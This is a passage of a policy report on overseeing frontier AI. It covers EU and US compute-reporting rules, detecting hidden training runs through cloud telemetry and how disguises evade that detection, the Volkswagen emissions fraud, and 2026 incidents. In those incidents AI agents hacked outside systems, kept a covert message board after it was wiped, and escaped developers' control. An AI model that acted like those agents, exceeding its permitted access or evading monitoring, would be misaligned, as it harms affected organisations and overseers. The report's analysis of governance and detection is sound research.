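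By late November the Commission had sent the two companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and how their safety practices had changed. By early December no fine or forced withdrawal of a general-purpose model was publicly known. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute. That criticism fits the Larkfield case, where the Commission would have no obvious reason to ask for the file.

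Staffing is part of the problem. Reports from the summer of 2026 put the team responsible for the most powerful models at between 35 and 38 people. That team had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico's reporting. The Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from Dagens PS, gives about 145 people for the whole AI Office and cites a researcher's estimate that supervision will probably take more than 150. It attributes the slow recruitment largely to EU pay scales, which can't match AI companies' salaries.

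The Commission has started to build its own expertise by appointing a scientific panel of 60 outside experts. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also developing secure facilities for testing models, so that it doesn't have to rely only on developers' statements. The panel and facilities should help it judge what models can do, but checking a utilisation figure is a different task, closer to auditing accounts.

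Political pressure could also make the Commission less willing to act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences after the Commission announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law. There is no public evidence that this pressure has stopped an AI Act case. Four months without a fine is a short time for a new authority that began by asking questions, and the lack of fines doesn't show whether the cause is caution, pressure or too few staff.

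### Evidence from cloud providers

If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company that owns them has its own records. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers how an authority could use these records to catch "compute structuring". The term comes from finance, where criminals split a large payment into smaller ones to stay below a reporting limit. An AI developer might similarly split a training run between accounts or cloud companies, running the parts one after another or at the same time. It might also disguise training as another kind of work.

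Splitting a training run doesn't reduce the total compute counted under the EU's cumulative rule. If Larkfield trained for a quarter of the time at each of four cloud companies, it would still have used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But no company would have seen more than 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so someone would have to combine the four companies' records to find the total.

Seferis and Fist argue that this is feasible if several assumptions hold. The first is that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. These companies must know who their customers are, record basic facts about each job, such as the hardware, duration and network traffic, and share information about large jobs with each other or with a central authority. Finally, the developer must want its model within about 18 months, because a method that stretches training to three years or more would produce an obsolete model.

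Cloud companies already collect most of the technical data and check their customers' identities, but central reporting exists only in part and would need governments in several jurisdictions to cooperate. The study's argument rests on these assumptions, and nobody has tested the method on real providers' records. The case for simultaneous splitting also depends on how well training works over slow connections. The experiments Seferis and Fist cited used only four groups of eight H100s, far fewer chips than a frontier run uses.

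The method also depends on knowing which jobs are training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a program can identify these jobs from readings that Nvidia chips already produce. They recorded nine measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of these reveals the customer's code or data, and collecting them doesn't slow the chip down. The program can pick out training partly because, during training, a model has to work backwards through its calculations to adjust its parameters. This takes about twice as many operations as producing an answer, so it uses more energy.

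The two researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to those used in large data centres. Some runs trained models, some used finished models to answer questions, and others did unrelated work such as video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. Over five rounds, the researchers invented ways to disguise training, then retrained the program to recognise them. The program classified 98.2% of runs correctly and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the non-training runs as training.

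Testing the program on disguises it had never seen is a better measure of how it would cope with a determined evader. The researchers withheld one family of disguises at a time, trained the program on the others, and tested it on the missing one. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% across 20 families, including some designed with knowledge of how earlier versions worked. But accuracy fell below 90% for five of the families, and for the hardest it ranged from 43% to 87%. So a developer that found a good disguise might escape detection more often than not.

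These results come from at most eight chips at a time, and nobody yet knows how well they carry over to a cluster of 10,000. A cloud company with 10,000 jobs that were not training would also falsely flag about 300 of them. This is manageable if a flag leads only to a question for the customer, but much less so if it triggers an investigation.

A more serious limit is that a developer with its own data centre controls all the software and could falsify the readings, whereas a customer who rents chips usually can't alter the readings that the cloud company takes. Rahman and Tajdari say that chips in a developer's own data centre would need built-in protection against tampering. xAI built its own data centre in Memphis, and Google trains on chips it owns, so neither depends on an independent cloud company whose records could contradict it.

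A reliable training detector would not have caught Larkfield's false figure either. It would show that 10,000 chips had spent 35 days training, which Larkfield admits. The "GPU utilisation" reading, one of the nine, measures how much of the time a chip is busy, but a busy chip may still achieve only 30% or 40% of its peak speed. Cloud records are therefore much more useful for detecting an undeclared run than for correcting the compute reported for a declared one.

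### Misreporting or hiding the whole run

If Larkfield falsifies only the utilisation figure, it can tell its landlord, its electricity supplier and most of its staff the truth. The engineers who measured 40% may never see the reported 30%, because the company doesn't publish its estimate and the Commission keeps it confidential. A handful of managers could therefore be enough to carry out the deception.

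But they would leave a written record of it. Under the guidelines, developers should document their assumptions, method and uncertainties, so the false 30% would be in a file with the correct chip counts and dates. The true figure would be in the training logs, and the people who ran the job would remember it. An engineer might mention it in a conference talk two years later, or a dismissed manager might report it through the confidential whistleblower tool that the AI Office opened in the summer of 2026. Larkfield could delete the logs, but it would then have to explain why it had kept all its other records.

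Hiding the whole run avoids creating a false compute estimate but requires many more lies. Larkfield would need a cover story for the chip seller, the utility and the building's owner, and two hundred employees would have to keep quiet for as long as the project lasted. Any one of them could reveal the run without knowing anything about FLOP. If Larkfield wants European customers, it will also have to release the model eventually, which will show that a training run took place. Hiding the run would therefore gain Larkfield only the months between the start of training and the release, and the deadline for notifying the Commission would have passed long before the release.

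For a company near the threshold, misreporting is therefore by far the easier choice. A company training a model 50 times larger has no believable utilisation figure that would put it under the threshold, so it would have to hide the run or stay out of the European market to avoid the stricter duties. A foreign intelligence service would probably have to steal the logs or recruit an engineer to learn either company's true utilisation.

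## United States federal oversight since 2023: whether a government asks

The United States once had a reporting duty much like the EU's but dropped it. President Joe Biden created the duty on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It doesn't need a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it in a day.

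According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the 2023 executive order on AI was the first real example of a legal threshold based on compute. It told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, a potentially dangerous general-purpose model. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

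A president needs a legal basis for imposing such duties on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for preparing industry to support national defence. The Act lets the government demand reports, inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony. These powers cover most of what a domestic regulator could need to find a hidden training run. Wilful refusal is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial next to the cost of a frontier training run, but a manager might take the prison term more seriously.

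Critics doubted that a defence law gave the government enough authority for the order. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, pointed out that broader social concerns, such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, had also motivated it. No court settled the question before the order lapsed.

In a message to Congress printed as *House Document 118-75*, Biden said the order would also require records on foreign customers who used American cloud services, including to train large models. Those records would have given Washington information about foreign AI projects that an intelligence service might otherwise have had to steal.

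### One survey and a draft rule

On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The answers are confidential by law. In September the department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). It expected the system to apply to "between zero and 15 companies", because all or nearly all the models then in use were still below the threshold.

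Suppose that Larkfield is an American company and plans to start a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 September. Under the proposed rule, its 15 April report must list everything it plans to do until 15 October, so Larkfield must declare the run four and a half months before it starts. The department then sends questions about training, security and testing. Larkfield has 30 days to answer them and 14 days to correct any incomplete answer.

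After the run, Larkfield would have to confirm in writing each quarter that it had no further large runs or clusters to report, until it had done so seven times in a row. If it secretly trained another model during that period, it would have to lie to a federal agency, a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. A company that had never reported anything could hide a run by staying silent.

The duty to report clusters was a partial check. It applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at the chip's 16-bit speed. If Larkfield rented such a cluster, the owner would have to report its existence and location, so the department could ask who was using it. But Larkfield could finish the run in less than four months with 50,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and a cluster of that size would fall below the threshold at 16-bit speed.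 The proposed rule had no routine inspections, so someone would have had to notice the missing report before the department used its stronger powers.

The department never tested any of this. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The government had carried out the survey but had no permanent reporting system. xAI released Grok 4, trained with an estimated five times the threshold for computing power, that July, almost six months after the order was rescinded.

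### Voluntary access to finished models

The Biden administration had also set up an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept testing voluntary, so a developer that declines to sign a testing agreement breaks no law. When a developer does sign, the centre normally examines its model after most of the training is over.

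Trump extended this approach on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" based on how good they are at hacking, as measured by classified benchmarks. The definition does not depend on compute. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this framework to create a licence or any other mandatory approval for new models.

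If Larkfield built a model with exceptional hacking skills and did not tell the federal government, it would face no penalty under the order. It could also use the model inside the company indefinitely, since the 30 days are tied to a planned release.

Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets the order as an attempt to gain visibility without an approval process, an approach "more favorable to industry". Under an earlier draft, the government would reportedly have asked for up to 90 days of access. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the White House withdrew that draft on 21 May, after Trump objected that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. The final order still includes the classified review.

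The government can still give companies orders when it chooses. In the same month, Washington made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. So a company can't assume that voluntary rules will protect it once a particular model alarms officials, though officials can only act on models they know about.

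### The White House Accord and the FTC inquiry

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document commits each company to four layers of control: monitoring its models during training and use, setting up an internal team to check that monitoring, hiring an outside auditor, and having a committee of independent directors oversee both. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing".

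The auditor and the internal team report to the company's own board. These commitments don't require a company to tell the government that it is training a model or how much compute it has used, and there is no legal penalty for breaking them. After the Accord, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no sign that the group would enforce the Accord.

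The companies have since accepted some deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by then. If the auditors do their work properly, they will produce the first records of large training runs to exist outside the developers' teams. A later regulator with the right powers could demand those records.

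The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, can already order a company to produce documents and answer questions, and can ask a court to enforce the order. On 30 September, one of its officials confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. A company under investigation would therefore have to disclose a training run if the FTC asked about it, but whether the FTC has asked is not public.

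The FTC's powers also make a false statement riskier than silence. If Larkfield published a false compute figure to reassure its customers, the FTC might treat that as deception, whereas publishing nothing would break no federal rule. In principle, the FTC could also treat a broken public promise under the Accord as deceptive, as it has with companies that ignored their own privacy policies. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, whose task includes keeping America ahead in AI, and the two roles could conflict.

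In November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate cases against foreign actors, criminals and companies that misuse AI, and advise on rules that support innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force adds prosecutors but does not create a duty to report.

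| Measure | Must a firm disclose a training run? | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | Yes, if it received the mandatory survey; the wider quarterly duty never took effect | Fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, for wilful refusal |
| Federal testing agreements | No general duty; a company chooses whether to sign | No penalty for declining to sign |
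| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No | No penalty |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | No | No legal penalty |
| FTC inquiry | Only if the FTC demands it | The FTC can go to court |

### What Congress has proposed

Congress has not passed a general AI safety law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached a full House vote. The best-known proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits, incident reports and published information about the most advanced models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the act's requirements would vary with the developer's size.

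The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, would bring the government closer to asking about training. Developers would have to give the NSA access to certain powerful models before release, along with information about how they trained them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days for its review, or 60 with an extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency might approve models by default. Because the duty arises only before release, the NSA could still learn about a training run months after it ended.

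Anthropic has circulated a draft bill too. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would make large developers test their models, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to regular outside evaluation. The government could block a model only through a federal judge, and only if the model threatened in the near future to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

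### Whether the government has the staff

A government might not ask for reports because it lacks the capacity to check them. But the 2024 rule would have produced only 60 notifications a year, from fifteen companies reporting quarterly. A small office could read that many, though it would need more skilled people to verify the figures, as in the Larkfield case in Europe.

Small budgets and low salaries would have limited that work. Congress gave the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024, and ordinary federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year, a fraction of what leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. The EU also struggles to recruit, but it kept its reporting requirement and staffed its office slowly.

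The federal government also has technical staff elsewhere. Executive Order 14409 assigns the classified assessment to the NSA, which employs many mathematicians and computer security experts. The order also directs the government's personnel office to expand recruitment of cybersecurity specialists. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He also wants more staff and money for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend hospitals, water systems and power grids. In November, Senate appropriators proposed giving the agency about $2.68 billion for 2027.

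These sums pay mostly for defending networks and can't be used to estimate how many officials could audit a training run. Still, a government with these resources could have kept a reporting system for 15 companies if it had wanted one. Limited capacity would have made the reports less reliable, but it doesn't explain well why the government abolished the duty to file them.

### Capture or an elected government's policy

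Some critics think the industry talked the government out of regulating it. For a 2024 study that RAND also released, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials discuss, as a way companies influence policy, and thirteen named direct advocacy. The study recorded the experts' beliefs but did not measure whether this influence changed any decision, and the interviews took place before Trump returned to office.

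There is newer evidence of close ties. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, held a temporary appointment as Trump's adviser on AI policy. Scott Kupor, one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. That firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were early backers of Leading the Future, a campaign fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board in November before it reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive.

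This shows that the industry had access and spent money, but capture requires that the influence changed the government's decisions. The main evidence against capture is that Trump announced the policy before he was elected. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the steps his administration has since taken in the same direction: an order to reduce regulatory burdens in January 2025, another against state AI rules that December, and a framework for Congress in March 2026. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that when the Accord appeared, the vice president said openly that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

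The administration has also acted against the wishes of some leading companies. It banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and made the company suspend its models in June. Several industry leaders asked for federal regulation in the autumn of 2026, but Trump ruled it out.

Part of the industry may still have captured the policy. Investors and chip makers gain from fast growth, while an established developer like Anthropic can better afford compliance and might benefit if smaller rivals can't. Donors could have prompted the campaign promise itself. Influence on the details, such as the cut from 90 days to 30, is easier to suspect. But the reported reason for that cut was competition with China, which an official could worry about without a lobbyist's prompting.

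Declared policy therefore explains the repeal of the reporting duty better than capture does. This is less clear for the terms of the Accord, whose signatories are the companies it is meant to restrain. More evidence may emerge soon, because the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate ties between the White House and the industry. The election also weakens the argument from democratic choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Trump remains president, though, so a new reporting law would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto.

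### Nothing to conceal

An American developer can now carry out a 10^27 FLOP training run with no general federal duty to report it. If the developer sells the resulting model in Europe, it has to report the compute to the European Commission. The Commission may therefore have a compute figure for an American training run that no federal rule requires the developer to give the US government.

The developer may still keep the run quiet so that competitors don't learn its plans, but this breaks no reporting rule. Federal officials have announced no discovery of an illegally unreported run since January 2025, but they had no reporting violations to find, so this is almost no evidence of how well a company could hide one. The buildings, power lines and chip purchases are as visible as before, and campaigners with a small aircraft could count turbines in Memphis during the same period.

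The 15 months under Biden's order offer little evidence either. Few if any companies had a training run large enough to report, the survey's answers are secret, and the permanent rule never took effect. A company might have lied in the survey without being caught, but a lie nobody checked would reveal little about how hard it is to deceive a domestic regulator. Judging that requires cases in which the regulator asked for the facts and could check the answers.

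## Volkswagen's diesel engines and the AI incidents of 2026: hiding what a product does

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated the official emissions test. It deceived regulators who asked for the facts, had laboratories to check them and could keep a product off the market. American AI developers mostly do not face regulators like that. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and accepted the statement of facts in the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which is an unusually full record of how a large company misled a domestic regulator.

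Before selling a model, Volkswagen needed approval from the federal Environmental Protection Agency and the California Air Resources Board. Both relied on a standard test in which the car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. In 2006 Volkswagen's managers realised that they could not build a diesel that met the new American limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, and still appealed to buyers. Their engineers wrote software that recognised the test pattern and ran the emission controls fully only during a test. On the road the software turned the controls down, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. A later version also checked whether the steering wheel was turning, which it doesn't do during a roller test.

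Some engineers objected in the autumn of 2006, but the manager in charge of engine development told a meeting to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 two other managers told engineers to destroy a document that explained the software. Staff at Volkswagen, its subsidiary Audi and an outside engineering firm knew about the cheating, but nobody told American regulators until August 2015. Larkfield would have to worry that any of its two hundred employees might talk, but Volkswagen's secret lasted nine years.

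### The road test and the 15 months after it

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an environmental research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that low-emission diesels were feasible, according to 2019 slides from CAFEE, the West Virginia University centre that did the work. The researchers who exposed the gap were not looking for fraud. In 2013 the centre's team drove three diesel cars in normal traffic with portable measuring equipment. The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one car covered nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and that two also went through the official test at the California board's laboratory. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project award at about $69,000.

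Two of the three cars were Volkswagens. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the federal limit for nitrogen oxide, and the other 5 to 20 times (WVU Today, 2015). The team delivered its findings in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). The measurements showed that the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxide on the road than in the laboratory, but they didn't establish why, since a fault in the exhaust system could have produced the same numbers.

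Finding the reason took another 15 months. The California board ran more tests and asked increasingly detailed questions. Volkswagen set up a task force, which briefed a manager on the possible fines per car. The managers chose to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014 employees told the board that driving patterns and technical problems explained the results. The company also presented a software update to regulators as an improvement, when it made the cars better at recognising the test.

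Volkswagen probably admitted the cheating because regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models for sale. On 19 August 2015 an employee, ignoring a script that managers had approved, told the California board that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers. As the company prepared its admission, employees destroyed documents, though Volkswagen later recovered many of them. The company admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the federal agency announced the violation on 18 September.

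Audi's larger diesel engine is a less familiar case, and perhaps a more worrying one, because a capable regulator accepted the company's word despite having reason to be suspicious. By early 2015 the California board suspected that this engine had the same problem and refused to approve new models until Audi answered. In March Audi's staff said that it did not, and the board approved the cars the next day. Those cars also contained cheating software, which Audi admitted that November.

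Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Together, these come to about $7,400 per car. Federal sentencing guidelines suggested a fine of at least $17 billion, but prosecutors took off about 20% for cooperation and credited the company with $11 billion it was already paying in compensation. The Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017) reports an earlier $15 billion settlement with car owners and environmental authorities, and charges against seven employees. Volkswagen had to recall 11 million cars worldwide, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*.

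### What AI developers disclosed in 2026, and when

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computers. The break-ins happened during internal testing and training, and some involved models that the companies never meant to release, which nobody outside could have bought and tested.

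| Event | When the developer learned of it | When the affected party or government learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; the prime minister's office heard on 19 September | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents attack the AI company Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July, by OpenAI's account | Hugging Face knew of the attack by 16 July and of OpenAI's role by 21 July | The attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
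| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | By 30 July | Date unclear | 30 July |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of official emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

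OpenAI's email arrived 84 days after the breach. The company may not have known about the breach for up to 55 of those days, because it found the incident in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The other 29 days are harder to excuse, since its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. But no published evidence shows that OpenAI was trying to hide it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the company has a policy of reporting more slowly, for security reasons, when an incident affects someone else. This is sensible for public reports, because publishing a security hole before the owner has closed it invites other attackers, but it doesn't explain the delay in telling the owner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that its protocols "were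 not up to scratch".

The Australian government caused part of the delay in telling the public. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it for nine days. Meanwhile, the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Albanese announced the breach himself in New York.

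The Australian government was also not OpenAI's own. According to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, an Australian taskforce is checking whether the company broke Australian law, but officials thought this unlikely. Australian officials had not found the intrusion themselves and were not told about it promptly.

### When a company can be said to know

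Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal alert on 19 July led the company to the agents' activity, and that it made the connection to Hugging Face a day later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

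OpenAI had warning signs well before either date. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it and unknowingly wiped the agents' message board, but the agents had built another by 8 July. OpenAI says the managers handling the July incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. If so, the company had detected the activity about six weeks before the attack without recognising what it was, and a regulator reading the same logs might also have failed to recognise it.

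Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had set up some evaluations wrongly, so its models attacked real organisations. The earliest case dated from April, at least three months before the announcement. Without knowing when Anthropic found out, nobody can say how much of that delay was slow detection and how much was slow reporting.

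On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported some 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German software wiki with about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They had reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

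This is the nearest AI equivalent of the West Virginia road test, but the researchers could study only what the agents had left on someone else's website. The incident may not have broken any rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU's code of practice for AI developers sets reporting deadlines of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A forgotten wiki full of odd messages doesn't clearly fit either category.

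### What state law makes developers report

California was the first American state to require developers to report such incidents. Its law SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

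The large developers must also publish a safety plan and follow it. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that they must send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. SB 53 therefore covers unreleased models, while the federal rules proposed in Congress mostly don't apply until release. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report such risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, but developers must describe the role of any outside evaluators. According to PolicyRisk, they must also keep for five years unredacted copies of what they publish.

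The definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The theft of some health statistics from a government server would probably not qualify. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that searches its logs less carefully has less to report.

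The public won't see the incident reports either. In Mississippi, journalists learned the actual number of xAI's turbines through a public-records request. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from such requests. The reports go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, California will publish an annual summary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the law, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. Failing to report or making false statements carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same subjects.

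In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had already broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety plan required. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. The company argued that the plan required those safeguards only for a model that combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it had no firm evidence that this one did. Whether OpenAI had complied therefore depended partly on its own judgement of what its model could do. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

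### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and later sent OpenAI a subpoena, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported. He sued the company on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. The complaint's title cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

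The complaint by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the cases. It alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI for something every major AI developer had encountered. No court has ruled on the allegations.

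Even if Bonta is right, OpenAI's conduct differs from Volkswagen's. Volkswagen's staff gave regulators explanations they knew were false. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and withheld details from his investigators, but OpenAI did tell them that there had been more than 80 incidents. That gives him something specific to ask about, much as the road test did for the California Air Resources Board.

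The penalties could be much smaller than Volkswagen's. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $200,000, but a court could count far more violations, such as one for each customer a false safety claim reached. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and change how it tests its models. Those orders might cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

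California had much more money at stake than Memphis or Southaven. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the report, this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The attorney general sued anyway, so a large economic interest doesn't always keep an authority from acting.

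### Misreporting what a model can do

A false compute figure helps only a developer near a legal threshold, but a misleading account of a model's abilities could help any developer whose safety duties depend on those abilities, including the largest developers.

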